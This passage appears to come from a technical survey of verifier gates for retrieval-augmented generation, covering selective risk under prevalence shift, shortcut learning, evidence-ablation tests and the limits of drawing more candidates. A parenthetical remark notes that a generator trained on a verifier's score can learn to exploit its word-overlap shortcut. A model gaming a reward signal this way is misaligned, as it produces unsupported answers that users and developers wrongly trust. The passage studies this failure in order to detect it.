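
| Candidates that are supported | Supported answers released | Unsupported answers released | Coverage | Selective risk |
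|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 720 | 40 | 76% | 5% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 55% | 18% |
| 20% | 180 | 160 | 34% | 47% |

If an unsupported answer does four times as much harm as a supported one does good, the gate is clearly worth having in the first row and barely worth having in the second. In the third, the company would do better to release no answers.

A change in the share also makes a calibrated score miscalibrated. If the score was calibrated when a share $\pi$ of candidates was supported, and the share is now $\pi'$, then an answer that used to have probability $p$ of being supported has a new probability $p'$, where

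$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If the share falls from 50% to 20%, the last factor is 1/4. A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1, which become 1 to 1, so only half of the answers with that score are now supported. To keep the same standard, the developer would have to raise the threshold from 0.8 to 0.94.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect outside question answering. Their detector searched share-price data for reactions to economic announcements, and they checked its detections against official calendars. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates, of which 100%, 82% and 10.5% were real announcements. Of the resulting detections, 0%, 9% and 82% were false. Someone who had validated the detector on the first two sets would have expected about 95% of its detections in the third to be real, but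 only 18% were. The formula for selective risk predicted this result closely, but the prediction used the detector's actual true-acceptance rate on the third set, which was 66%, compared with 90% on the first. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic, but not the assumption that both rates stay the same in a new setting.

The share of bad answers varies this much in language-model systems too. In *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026), five models hallucinated in 44% to 77% of their answers to the same kind of medical question. *HalluScan* (2026) found rates from 2.5% on a commonsense test to 93% on questions about common misconceptions. Replacing the generator or opening the assistant to a new department could therefore greatly change the share of bad answers.

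A developer can estimate the new share without new labels. If $A$ is the share of candidates that the gate accepts, $T$ its true-acceptance rate and $F$ its false-acceptance rate, then

$$\pi = \frac{A - F}{T - F}.$$

In the table, acceptance falls from 55% to 34% between the last two rows. For the last row, the formula gives (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 0.20, which is the correct share. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, showed that this estimate stays unbiased when the share changes, as long as $T$ and $F$ stay the same. When they applied it to a language model that judged which of two chat responses people preferred, it removed most of the bias, but the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

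The assumption about $T$ and $F$ often fails in support checking. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five verifiers on 14 sets of claims. On one set, ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck had the same balanced accuracy, but with the two rates roughly swapped.

Godbole and Jia also tried the correction on RAGTruth. They estimated $T$ and $F$ from one generator's labelled answers, then used them to correct the estimated error rates of five other generators. The table gives the average error of those estimates in percentage points.

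| RAGTruth source | No correction | Correction with $T$ and $F$ |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper articles (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 |
| Web questions (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| Business data (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 |

The correction made three of the four estimates worse. It did especially badly when the labelled answers came from the most reliable generator, which produced too few unsupported answers to estimate $F$ well. A sudden fall in the acceptance rate is still a useful warning that something has changed, but the developer needs fresh labels to find out what.

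### When the ranking breaks

*RAGScope*, the first check that takes a few milliseconds, compares the wording of an answer with the evidence without using a language model. Its simplest score is the share of the answer's words, excluding common ones such as "the", that do not appear in the evidence. A learned version uses logistic regression to combine this score with about ten other features. These include the lengths of the answer and the evidence, the overlap of longer words, the longest run of matching words, the best-matching sentence, and the share of the answer's numbers that appear in the evidence. An enhanced version adds four similarity measures, including ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order.

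The RAGScope team first tested the enhanced version on 2,700 RAGTruth answers from three tasks. Each source text has six answers, which the team kept together so that no text appeared in both the training and test data. The team also calculated word statistics from the training data alone.

Operators can set budgets instead of thresholds. A review budget of 10% sends the riskiest tenth of the answers to a reviewer, and an acceptance budget of 50% releases the least risky half.

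| Task | Unfaithful overall | Unfaithful in the riskiest 10% | Unfaithful in the least risky 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 17.8% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| Summarising | 22.7% | 45.6% | 13.6% |
| Turning data into text | 64.3% | 84.4% | 53.6% |
| All together | 34.9% | 74.8% | 14.1% |

The last row overstates how well the gate works within some tasks. When the tasks share one queue, the score can do well partly by marking data-to-text answers as risky, since most of them are unfaithful. Within that task, releasing only the half scored least risky reduces the share of unfaithful answers from 64% to just 54%. AUROC is also higher for all answers together (0.798) than within the individual tasks (0.663 to 0.771).

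The team also ran two verifiers, a small NLI cross-encoder and Vectara's hallucination detector HHEM, on the same answers using an ordinary processor.

| Method | AUROC | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unmatched words | 0.779 | 0.7 ms |
| ROUGE-L alone | 0.792 | 3.6 ms |
| RAGScope, enhanced | 0.798 | 6.2 ms |
| NLI cross-encoder | 0.560 | 146 ms |
| HHEM | 0.655 | 223 ms |

RAGScope was 23 to 36 times as fast as the two verifiers and ranked the answers better, but its lead over ROUGE-L alone was not statistically significant. The comparison also put the verifiers at a disadvantage, because the NLI model received only the three source sentences that shared the most words with the answer, and HHEM received a source cut off at 512 tokens. The team warn that longer inputs, splitting answers into claims or calibration might improve both. An NLI cross-encoder scored 0.721 in Bouke's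 test on single sentences from RAGTruth, so the set-up probably accounts for part of the gap between RAGScope and the verifiers.

The ranking did not hold on HaluBench, a collection of 14,900 examples from six sources. The learned version reached an AUROC of 0.879 when its training and test examples were drawn from all six. The team then trained it on five sources and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each source.

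| Source held out | Share of unmatched words, no training | Learned version, trained on the other five |
|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 0.509 | 0.509 |
| FinanceBench | 0.487 | 0.494 |
| RAGTruth | 0.702 | 0.218 |
| covidQA | 0.731 | 0.594 |
| HaluEval | 0.894 | 0.492 |
| PubMedQA | 0.540 | 0.487 |
| Average | 0.644 | 0.466 |

On four of the six sources, the learned version did about as well as guessing. On RAGTruth, it gave the faithful answer the worse score in 78% of pairs, so a gate that released the best-scoring answers would have preferred the unfaithful ones. The features still contained useful information, because the share of unmatched words alone scored 0.702 there. The team conclude that the regression had learned how answer format and word overlap relate to the labels in particular sources. For example, if the good answers in the training sources are mostly short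 phrases, the regression may treat length as a sign of error, which would be misleading for a source with long answers.

The fall from 0.879 to 0.466 overstates the loss. The 0.879 figure pools all six sources, so it partly reflects how well the score tells sources apart, as with the RAGTruth tasks, while the 0.466 figure averages separate results for the six sources. A fairer comparison uses the team's final experiment, in which they trained the learned version only on labelled answers from the target source and again averaged the results over the six sources.

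| Labelled answers from the target source | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 0.675 |
| 200 | 0.685 |

With 25 labels, the learned version recovered only to about the level of the untrained word count (0.644). With 200, it still ranked an unfaithful answer as riskier than a faithful one in only 69% of pairs. The team recommend using the untrained score when no target labels exist, and keeping a learned gate off until a test on the target data shows that it works. The labels in this experiment came from the same source as the test answers, so the results don't show how long a repaired gate would keep working as a company's documents and questions change. Word overlap also can't catch an answer that contradicts the evidence using the same words.

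### Near-perfect calibration on one benchmark

In *HALT-RAG*, Goswami and Kurra (2025) report some of the lowest calibration errors for a verifier of this kind. Their verifier splits the source into 320-token windows and scores them with two NLI models. A simple classifier combines the highest and average scores with text lengths and word overlap, and a final step converts its output into a probability of hallucination. They tested the verifier on HaluEval, choosing a separate threshold for each task. HaluEval contains roughly equal numbers of good and hallucinated answers, so we can estimate a gate's selective risk from their results.

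| Task | ECE | Hallucinations caught | Flagged answers that were hallucinated | Approximate selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.005 | 97.4% | 98.4% | 3% |
| Summarising | 0.011 | 85.1% | 71.2% | 18% |
| Dialogue | 0.013 | 77.6% | 70.6% | 25% |

All three calibration errors are tiny, but a dialogue gate would release roughly eight times the share of hallucinated answers that a question-answering gate would. The summarising gate would withhold about a third of the good summaries.

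The calibration errors are probably too low as well. Goswami and Kurra used cross-validation, so the classifier never scored an answer it had trained on. But they then fitted the final conversion to those scores and appear to have measured the ECE on the same answers. For summaries and dialogue, the conversion was isotonic regression, which fits a step function and sets each step to the observed share of hallucinations. This makes the calibration error small almost automatically when it is measured on the data used for fitting.

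Like RAGScope's 0.879, HALT-RAG's results come from training and testing within one benchmark, so its calibration error of 0.005 on HaluEval gives little indication of how the score would behave on a company's own documents. SURE-RAG's reversal between HotpotQA and HaluBench also shows that a good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

### Recalibrating on target data

A developer who moves a gate to a new setting needs labelled answers from that setting, first to check the AUROC. If the ranking is still good, Platt scaling can correct both a wrong scale and a changed share, because changing $b$ multiplies the odds for every answer by the same factor. If the ranking is no longer good, rescaling won't help, and the developer has to retrain the scoring rule or choose another one. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which compares ways of recalibrating language-model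 judges, restricts $a$ to zero or above, so its version of Platt scaling can't correct an inverted ranking. Without this restriction it could, but a few unrepresentative labels might also cause it to invert a good ranking.

A system that handles different tasks can benefit from a separate threshold for each. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (2022) found that verifiers needed higher thresholds on one set of news summaries than on another, so any single threshold was likely to do badly on at least one of them. In the RAGScope test, releasing half of the answers gave a risk of 7% for questions and 54% for data-to-text, so a developer might release many answers to questions and almost no data-to-text outputs. Each threshold needs its own labelled answers, so dividing 300 among three tasks leaves only 100 for each.

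### Auditing released and rejected answers

Once the gate is running, the developer can measure selective risk by having people check a random sample of the released answers. A clean result proves less than it may seem. If a share $r$ of released answers is unsupported, the probability that 300 random ones include no unsupported answer is

$$(1-r)^{300}.$$

If a fraction $r$ of released answers are unsupported, a random audit of 300 of them will find no errors with probability $(1 - r)^{300}$. This probability is 5% when $r$ is 0.99%, so a gate with that error rate would pass the audit about one time in twenty. After finding no errors in 300 answers, the developer can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. A company that releases 50,000 answers a month could still be showing its users nearly 500 unsupported ones.

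If an audit of $n$ answers finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. The limit is about 10% after 30 answers with no errors, and showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error in 300 answers raises the limit from about 1% to about 1.6%. The calculation requires a random sample, so an audit of answers that users complained about would not give a valid limit.

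Auditing only released answers doesn't show how many good answers the gate withholds. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 cases that a verifier had flagged. Of these, 284 were true hallucinations, 235 were the verifier's mistakes, and 87 involved differences between sources or between versions of a guideline. An audit of flagged answers alone misses the hallucinations that the gate lets through. In the repair experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues, the detector missed 203 answers that human annotators had marked as hallucinated, about 11% of the answers it let through, and the repair step never ran on them.

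With both audits, the developer can also estimate the gate's acceptance rates. Suppose it releases 5,500 of 10,000 answers, and reviewers check 300 released and 300 rejected ones. Of these, 54 released answers (18%) are unsupported and 33 rejected answers (11%) are supported. Applied to all 10,000 answers, these percentages give about 4,510 supported answers among those released and 495 among those rejected. The gate therefore accepts about 4,510 of 5,005 supported answers, a true-acceptance rate of 90%. The same method gives a false-acceptance rate of 20%. If a later pair of audits finds a higher selective risk but the same two rates, the generator is probably producing more unsupported answers. If the rates have changed, the verifier is behaving differently on the new answers, and the developer should check its ranking before adjusting the threshold.

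## What goes wrong when the verifier does not use the evidence?

A score can also fail on new answers because the verifier never compared answers with evidence. Training adjusts a verifier to predict the labels in its examples, and the verifier can use any feature that predicts them. A feature that does so without establishing support is a shortcut, and verifiers can learn several kinds.

- *The wording of the claim.* If the people who wrote a dataset's false claims often did so by adding "not", that word predicts the label whatever the evidence contains.
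- *Word overlap.* Supported claims tend to share more words with their evidence than unsupported ones.
- *Length.* Complete evidence is often longer than evidence with a piece missing.
- *Traces of the dataset's construction.* If an empty evidence field always goes with the label "insufficient", the verifier only has to notice that the field is empty.
- *Memory.* A language model may know from pretraining whether the claim is true.

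Researchers first documented the problem in fact verification on FEVER, a 2018 set of 185,445 claims to check against Wikipedia. Schuster and colleagues showed in 2019 that classifiers given only the claim were competitive on FEVER with verifiers that read the evidence, as *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) recounts. In 2021 Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay released VitaminC, a dataset of contrastive pairs in which a small factual change in the evidence can change the right label. When it does, a verifier can't label both halves of the pair correctly from the claim alone.

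### How "16 weeks" passes the gate

Suppose passage 1 of the leave policy reads "Full-time staff get 16 weeks of parental leave" and passage 2 reads "Part-time staff get a pro rata share of the full-time entitlement". A crude verifier ignores "a" and "of" and scores an answer by the share of its remaining words that appear in the evidence. The wrong answer "Part-time staff get 16 weeks" scores 5 out of 5, because passage 2 contains "part-time" and passage 1 contains the rest. The correct answer, "Part-time staff get a pro rata share of 16 weeks", scores 8 out of 8, so no threshold can accept it and reject the wrong one.

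Trained verifiers are less crude, but one that leans on overlap will make the same mistake. In the original example "16 weeks" scored 0.82 and passed the gate at 0.7. An answer about travel expenses would have failed, so a developer who tested the gate only on unrelated answers would think it worked. In a RAG system, errors often stay on topic, like the ChatGPT hallucinations that Sinha's detector could barely tell apart from supported answers. (A generator trained on the score can also learn to exploit the shortcut.)

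### Training on negatives that are too easy

Qiu and colleagues found how strong these cues can be when they tried to build a benchmark for their verifier, SURE-RAG, from SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts. For each claim they kept the decisive sentences, removed some of them, or substituted other text. They then trained classifiers on one cue each and divided each classifier's Macro-F1 by SURE-RAG's. A ratio above 1 means the single-cue classifier scored higher than the full verifier.

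| What the classifier could see | Macro-F1 relative to SURE-RAG |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.92 |
| The evidence alone | 1.29 |
| Length alone | 1.21 |
| Word overlap alone | 1.41 |

SURE-RAG uses HotpotQA for its main results and keeps SciFact only as a warning about shortcuts. Shortcuts were weaker in HotpotQA but still present. Word overlap alone reached a Macro-F1 of 0.610 there, about two thirds of SURE-RAG's score and slightly higher than the score of the rule that takes the maximum over passages.

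In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, the same three researchers tested what different kinds of "insufficient" examples teach a verifier. Their protocol, NEI-CAP, records how each example with insufficient evidence came about. (NEI stands for "not enough information".) They made five versions of SciFact. The supported and refuted claims stayed comparable across versions, and only the evidence for the insufficient ones changed:

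- a fixed marker meaning "no evidence";
- passages about something else;
- sentences from predictable positions in a document that don't settle the claim;
- passages that a keyword search ranked highly for the claim but that don't settle it;
- text from an abstract cited for the claim, without settling it.

The first three are easy to recognise by format, position or topic. The last two are hard to recognise because the evidence is related to the claim but incomplete, like passage 1 without passage 2.

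Qiu and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small cross-encoder, on each version. The verifier trained with the fixed marker recognised insufficient evidence perfectly when the test used the same marker, but its F1 for "insufficient" was zero on both hard versions. Two other small models had the same results across five training runs each. The next table gives results on 54 hard cases that two annotators had confirmed as insufficient.

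| Insufficient examples used in training | Hard cases recognised |
|---|---|
| Fixed marker | 0% |
| Predictable positions | 0% |
| Unrelated passages | 22% |
| All three easy kinds | 18% |
| Cited abstracts | 68% |
| Keyword matches | 69% |
| Both hard kinds | 77% |
| All five kinds | 92% |

The marker is artificial, so the result for unrelated passages matters more in practice. Developers often create negatives by pairing a claim with a random passage, and a verifier trained that way accepted 57% of the hard cases. Suppose half of the test answers are supported and the other half come with unrelated evidence. If a gate accepts 90% of the supported answers and 5% of the others, selective risk is about 5%. If users' unsupported answers instead come with related evidence and the gate accepts 57% of them, selective risk rises to about 39%.

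Fifty-four cases are enough to distinguish 0% from 69%, but not 68% from 69%. Most of the experiment also uses one kind of text. Smaller tests on FEVER and on HoVer, whose claims need several facts, showed the same pattern, with an F1 of 1 on the marker and 0 on related but incomplete evidence. The HoVer test is the closest to the leave example because it removed one necessary fact.

Fine-tuning can remove an ability that a larger model already has. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 96% of the 54 hard cases, partly because it overused the "insufficient" label, applying it to 45% of the full test when only 34.5% was insufficient. After fine-tuning with the fixed marker, it recognised 1%. A developer who fine-tunes a general model on easy negatives could therefore improve its benchmark score while making it a worse gate.

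### Verdicts that outlast the evidence

A language model's verdict from memory is often correct, so a correct verdict does not show that the model used the evidence. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models depend on the evidence by removing it. A model receives a claim and a document, gives a verdict and names the sentences it relied on. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again, for four rounds. The full document supports or refutes each claim, so a verifier that depends on evidence should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

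The test divides the accuracy $a_r$ after $r$ deletions by the original accuracy $a_0$, and still counts the original label as correct. If a verifier uses only the evidence, $a_r/a_0$ should fall to zero.

| Verifier, on FEVER | Original accuracy | Share left after one deletion | Share left after four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 87% | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 83% | 33% | 5% |
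| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81% | 25% | 2% |

These are older and mostly small models, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Persistence after one deletion is also weak evidence of memory, because the document may contain a second sentence that establishes the claim, which the verifier can correctly use. On SciFact, GPT-4o mini kept 37% of its accuracy after one deletion but only 1% after four, which fits this explanation. The 22% and 32% left on FEVER after four deletions are harder to explain without memory, since the claims concern Wikipedia facts that the models probably saw in training.

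Deng and colleagues also examined Llama's internal activity. On three of their four datasets, as they removed sentences from the document, this activity moved towards what it was when Llama judged the claim from general knowledge alone. Some of that movement would happen anyway, because a shortened document is more like no document. But the activity moved much less in a version of Llama that they had trained to depend on evidence, so shorter input is unlikely to be the whole cause.

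A verifier's reliance on memory does little harm when the documents agree with that memory, but it could do a lot of harm in a staff assistant. If many companies offer 12 weeks, the verifier might accept "12 weeks" because the answer is typical, even after the company using the assistant has changed its policy.

### Does the verifier confirm the answer it is shown?

A verifier usually sees the proposed answer before it looks for support, and this may bias what it finds. Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026), in *B-CARE*, tested the idea on stance detection, the task of deciding whether a text favours, opposes or takes no position on something. Three models first assigned labels to 5,206 texts from four datasets. Llama 3.3 70B then graded the evidence for every possible label from 0 to 3, either without knowing the proposed label or with it in the prompt. The estimated risk of an error was

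$$R = (\text{highest grade for any other label}) - (\text{grade for the proposed label}).$$

The blind grades ranked wrong labels above correct ones with an average AUROC of 0.735, compared with 0.710 when Llama had access to the proposal. Blind grading did better in all 12 combinations of dataset and model. In 7 of them, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, before correcting for the 12 comparisons.

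A tendency to confirm proposals would produce this pattern by raising the grades of wrong ones, but so would anything else that makes the grades noisier. AUROC doesn't show whether the verifier became more lenient, and judging a text's stance is a different task from checking support. A direct test would compare how many unsupported answers the verifier accepts with and without being shown which answer the generator chose.

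A support verifier needs an answer to score, so it can't be completely blind. It can still grade "16 weeks", "12 weeks" and "a pro rata share of 16 weeks" together without being given the generator's preferred answer. The grades can then be reused for other generators. Sabbaghan and Caragea needed 5,206 verifier calls for their three models, compared with 6,544 for a version that was given each distinct proposal.

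### A better score with the same answers

Some benchmarks try to exclude guessing by giving credit only when a system returns both the right verdict and the right evidence. The strict score in FEVEROUS, a successor to FEVER that includes tables, is the share of claims for which a system returns a correct verdict and a complete set of annotated evidence. But a high score doesn't show that the system used the evidence to reach its verdict.

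Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, ran four trained verifiers separately on the evidence that two earlier systems, DCUF and UnifEE, had retrieved for 7,890 FEVEROUS claims. They then scored every set of verdicts with each system's evidence, including two artificial combinations in which a verdict produced from one system's evidence gets credit for the other's.

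| Evidence the verifier read | Strict score with DCUF evidence | Strict score with UnifEE evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DCUF | 32.4% | 40.3% |
| UnifEE | 32.9% | 42.0% |

Replacing DCUF evidence with UnifEE evidence for both the verifier and the scorer raises the strict score by 9.6 points, from 32.4% to 42.0%, but raises verdict accuracy by only 2.0 points, from 68.1% to 70.1%. Most of the gain in the strict score appears even when the verdicts stay the same. Replacing only the evidence submitted to the scorer adds 7.9 points with the verdicts from DCUF evidence and 9.1 points with those from UnifEE evidence.

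Better evidence improves a system that shows its sources, but in the top right cell the verifier gets credit for evidence it never read. The strict score measures how often a correct verdict and complete evidence occur together, not whether one depends on the other. A developer might therefore choose a new verifier because of a 9.6-point gain that came from a better retriever.

The strict score also hid a more basic fault in all four verifiers, which labelled every claim as supported or refuted, including the 501 whose reference label was "not enough information". A gate built on these verifiers would never withhold an answer on the grounds that the evidence was incomplete.

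### Four tests for a developer

A developer can test whether a verifier uses the evidence by changing the evidence while keeping the answer fixed. The tests start with supported answers that the verifier accepts.

1. Hide the evidence.
2. Swap it for evidence that belongs to another question or leads to another verdict.
3. Remove one necessary passage and keep the rest.
4. Change one fact in the evidence, such as a number, date or name.

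The table applies them to the answer "Part-time staff get a pro rata share of 16 weeks". One invented verifier uses the word-overlap score described above, and the other ignores the evidence and always returns 0.90. The gate is at 0.7.

| Evidence | Should the answer pass? | Word-overlap score | Score from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages 1 and 2 | Yes | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| None | No | 0.00 | 0.90 |
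| "All staff must claim travel expenses within 30 days" | No | 0.13 | 0.90 |
| Passage 2 only | No | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Both passages, with 16 changed to 18 | No | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Every test detects the verifier that relies on memory, but only the last two detect the one that relies on overlap.

Hiding the evidence is an easy test that needs no new labels, but a verifier can pass it by learning that an empty field means "insufficient". The models trained with the fixed marker would pass perfectly. Chen and Li hid the evidence from two general models with 8 billion parameters, using 64 claims from each of three benchmarks. Qwen3 returned "not enough information" every time, and Llama 3.1 returned either that or an unusable reply in all but one case. But the same Llama model kept 32% of its FEVER accuracy after four deletions in the ablation study, where it still had text on the topic. The prompts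 differed, so the comparison is loose, but related text seems to make guesses more likely than an empty field does.

Agreement with the original labels can be misleading in this test. With no evidence, Qwen3 was "correct" on 84% of the SciFact cases only because 84% of them were labelled "not enough information". Developers should therefore count the answers that still pass without evidence, rather than the verdicts that match the original labels.

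A swap can be more informative if the developer knows which verdict the new evidence should produce. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026) trained GPT-2, a small older language model, on 50,000 FEVER examples. A simple classifier predicted one of the three FEVER labels from the model's internal activity at the words of the evidence. When they kept the claim and swapped the evidence, the prediction matched the new label about 46% of the time, the original label about 23%, and the third label the rest of the time. Guessing would match the new label about a third of the time, so the classifier responded to the evidence only weakly.

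That 46% result doesn't show how often verifiers in use follow their evidence. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so if the evidence came before the claim, as the paper's description suggests, the model's activity at the evidence words could not yet reflect the claim. The classifier then had to guess how the two were related from the evidence alone. In a second run, on a model trained from scratch, classifiers that could also use the activity at the claim followed the swap 96–97% of the time. Ananthula and Kumarappan attribute the high accuracy of such classifiers to the claim's wording, but the swap left the claim unchanged, so its wording alone can't explain why the predictions changed. The classifiers may have compared the claim with the evidence, or they may have used cues in the new evidence, and a swap doesn't distinguish between these.

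Verdicts can also change when the evidence is reordered but its content stays the same. When Chen and Li tested this, the two models kept their verdicts in 80–85% of cases on FEVER and FEVEROUS. If swapping in different evidence changes 30% of a verifier's verdicts and reordering changes 20%, the new content may account for little of the change, so a developer should run both tests.

Removing one necessary passage detects verifiers that accept related but incomplete evidence, so it is the test closest to what goes wrong with the leave policy. A necessary passage can be hard to identify, because another may contain the same fact. Qiu and colleagues compared SURE-RAG's probability of support with and without a necessary fact, and it fell in every case, by 0.42 on average. But a fall from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as a success in their test, even though 0.75 still passes a gate with a threshold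 of 0.7. A gate's developer needs to know the share of altered cases that still reach the threshold.

Changing one fact in the evidence is the strictest test of whether a verifier relies on word overlap, since almost every word stays the same. The test should include claims with both the old and the new value. If 16 is changed to 18, "a pro rata share of 16 weeks" should fail and "a pro rata share of 18 weeks" should pass. A verifier that rejects both may be relying on memory or reacting to signs that the text was edited. The test covers only the kinds of fact that the developer edits. A verifier could pass a test that changes only numbers and still miss the difference between "full-time" and "part-time".

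SURE-RAG passed between 97% and 100% of its evidence-change tests on HotpotQA but still did badly on the natural answers in HaluBench, so these tests are not enough on their own.

### How well training repairs the fault

The ablation study includes a training method called REAL, in which each claim appears twice, once with the full document and its correct verdict, and once with the evidence removed and the verdict "not enough information". The model has to change its verdict when only the evidence changes. Deng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on FEVER and compared it with a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the full documents alone.

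| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, REAL | Share left after one deletion, ordinary | Share left after one deletion, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 96.2% | 95.7% | 89% | 1% |
| SciFact | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90% | 8% |
| Check-COVID | 87.9% | 88.9% | 91% | 7% |
| Climate-FEVER | 84.5% | 74.9% | 96% | 4% |

On FEVER the two models have almost the same accuracy, but when the evidence is removed, the ordinary fine-tuned model keeps nearly all of its verdicts and REAL keeps almost none. The change carries over to three datasets that REAL was not trained on. However, Deng and colleagues left out all claims that FEVER labels as "not enough information", so ordinary fine-tuning never gave the model an example of that verdict. The model may keep its verdicts as much because of this gap as because of memory, and training it on a few thousand examples with insufficient evidence might have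 removed much of the effect.

The same omission limits the results for REAL. Both its training and its test use deleted evidence, and it was not tested on claims whose evidence was insufficient to begin with. REAL also removes all the annotated evidence at once. For the leave policy, it would delete both passages, which teaches the verifier to require some evidence but not all of it. MiniCheck's synthetic documents leave out one sentence of a necessary pair, so they train the verifier more directly to require all the evidence.

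REAL lost about 10 points of accuracy on Climate-FEVER. The evidence in that dataset consists of isolated sentences from several sources, and REAL may have made the verifier too likely to label it insufficient. Every test claim was either supported or refuted, so each "insufficient" label counted as an error. A gate that used this verifier would withhold some good answers for the same reason.

Training on a mix of negatives can also help, and it need not make a verifier overuse the "insufficient" label. After fine-tuning on all five kinds, Qwen2.5-7B labelled 34.3% of the test as insufficient, almost exactly the true share, and got better at recognising refuted claims. It found 86% of the 54 confirmed hard cases, versus 90% after training on only the two hard kinds. DeBERTa did better with all five, so there is no clear best mixture.

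Hard negatives have to be labelled correctly, and automatic selection makes mistakes. When Qiu and colleagues had annotators check 250 candidates, 14 were supported and 13 refuted. Training on unchecked examples would teach the verifier to reject some good answers. The same risk arises in REAL when a document still contains valid evidence after the deletion. To reduce it, Deng and colleagues had three language models search each document for evidence the annotators had missed, and also removed the sentences that most of the models selected.

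## Why does drawing more answers stop helping?

Even a verifier that passes all four tests accepts some unsupported answers. A pipeline that reranks many candidates, or draws again whenever the verifier rejects one, gives the generator more chances to write such an answer. Whether the extra draws help depends on how often the generator is right and how often the verifier accepts its wrong answers.

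### The success formula

Take a single question, and call a candidate good if the evidence supports it. Let $p$ be the chance that a candidate is good, $t$ the chance that the verifier accepts a good candidate, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a bad one. These are the true- and false-acceptance rates on this question alone, and they can differ from the verifier's averages. Each draw then ends in one of three ways:

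- a good candidate passes, with probability $a = tp$;
- a bad candidate passes, with probability $f(1-p)$;
- the verifier rejects the candidate, with probability $1-s$, where $s = a + f(1-p)$.

Suppose the system draws $N$ candidates, shows one at random from those that pass, and abstains if none do. The chance that at least one passes is $1-(1-s)^N$. Any candidate that passes is good with probability $a/s$. Therefore

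$$P(\text{good answer shown}) = \frac{a}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right).$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula and extends it to several generators. As $N$ grows, the term in brackets approaches 1, so success approaches $a/s$ but never exceeds it. The same formula applies to a system that stops at the first candidate to pass, because choosing at random among the accepted candidates is the same as shuffling all the candidates and taking the first accepted one.

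The formula assumes that the candidates for a question are independent, meaning that the result of one draw doesn't affect the probabilities for the next. Short answers often break this assumption. If the generator writes "16 weeks" in eight draws out of ten, the verifier scores it 0.82 each time, and the ten draws may contain only two or three different answers. Iyengar warns that such duplicates can bias the formula, especially when $N$ is large.

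### A hard question and an easy one

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of good candidates and 10% of bad ones. On a hard question, only 5% of candidates are good, so $a = 0.045$, $s = 0.14$ and the ceiling is 32%. On an easy question, 60% are good and the ceiling is 93%.

| Question and number of draws | Good answer shown | Bad answer shown | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 1 draw | 4.5% | 9.5% | 86% |
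| Hard, 3 draws | 12% | 25% | 64% |
| Hard, 10 draws | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Easy, 1 draw | 54% | 4% | 42% |
| Easy, 10 draws | 93% | 7% | 0% |

Retrying until an answer passes the gate works well on the easy question, but on the hard one it mostly turns abstentions into bad answers. Ten draws instead of one reduce abstentions on the hard question by 64 points, of which 43 become bad answers and 21 become good ones.

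A developer who tracks only how often at least one answer is accepted would see what looks like an improvement on the hard question, from 14% to 78%. *RSRCC* (2026), which describes a pipeline for building a benchmark about changes in satellite images, makes a similar argument for drawing more candidates. It proves that the chance of accepting at least one candidate rises with $N$ and concludes that more good annotations survive. That conclusion can be true even if the number of bad annotations that survive rises faster.

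### Why the best number of draws is often small

On a single question, the number of draws doesn't change the selective risk. An accepted answer to the hard question is bad 68% of the time, whether it came from the first draw or the tenth. Every extra draw helps if accepted answers to the question do more good than harm on average. If they do more harm, it is best not to draw any.

A system receives a mixture of easy and hard questions that aren't labeled by difficulty. Suppose 80 of every 100 are like the easy question and 20 are like the hard one, and a bad answer does four times as much harm as a good one does good.

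| Maximum draws | Good answers shown | Bad answers shown | Selective risk | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 5 | 10% | 24 |
| 2 | 63 | 8 | 11% | 31 |
| 3 | 71 | 10 | 12% | 31 |
| 5 | 77 | 13 | 14% | 26 |
| 10 | 79 | 16 | 17% | 15 |

The value peaks at three draws, where it is slightly higher than at two. By then the system has answered nearly all of the easy questions, so most of the remaining ones are hard. Going from five draws to ten adds about 3 good answers and 3 bad ones.

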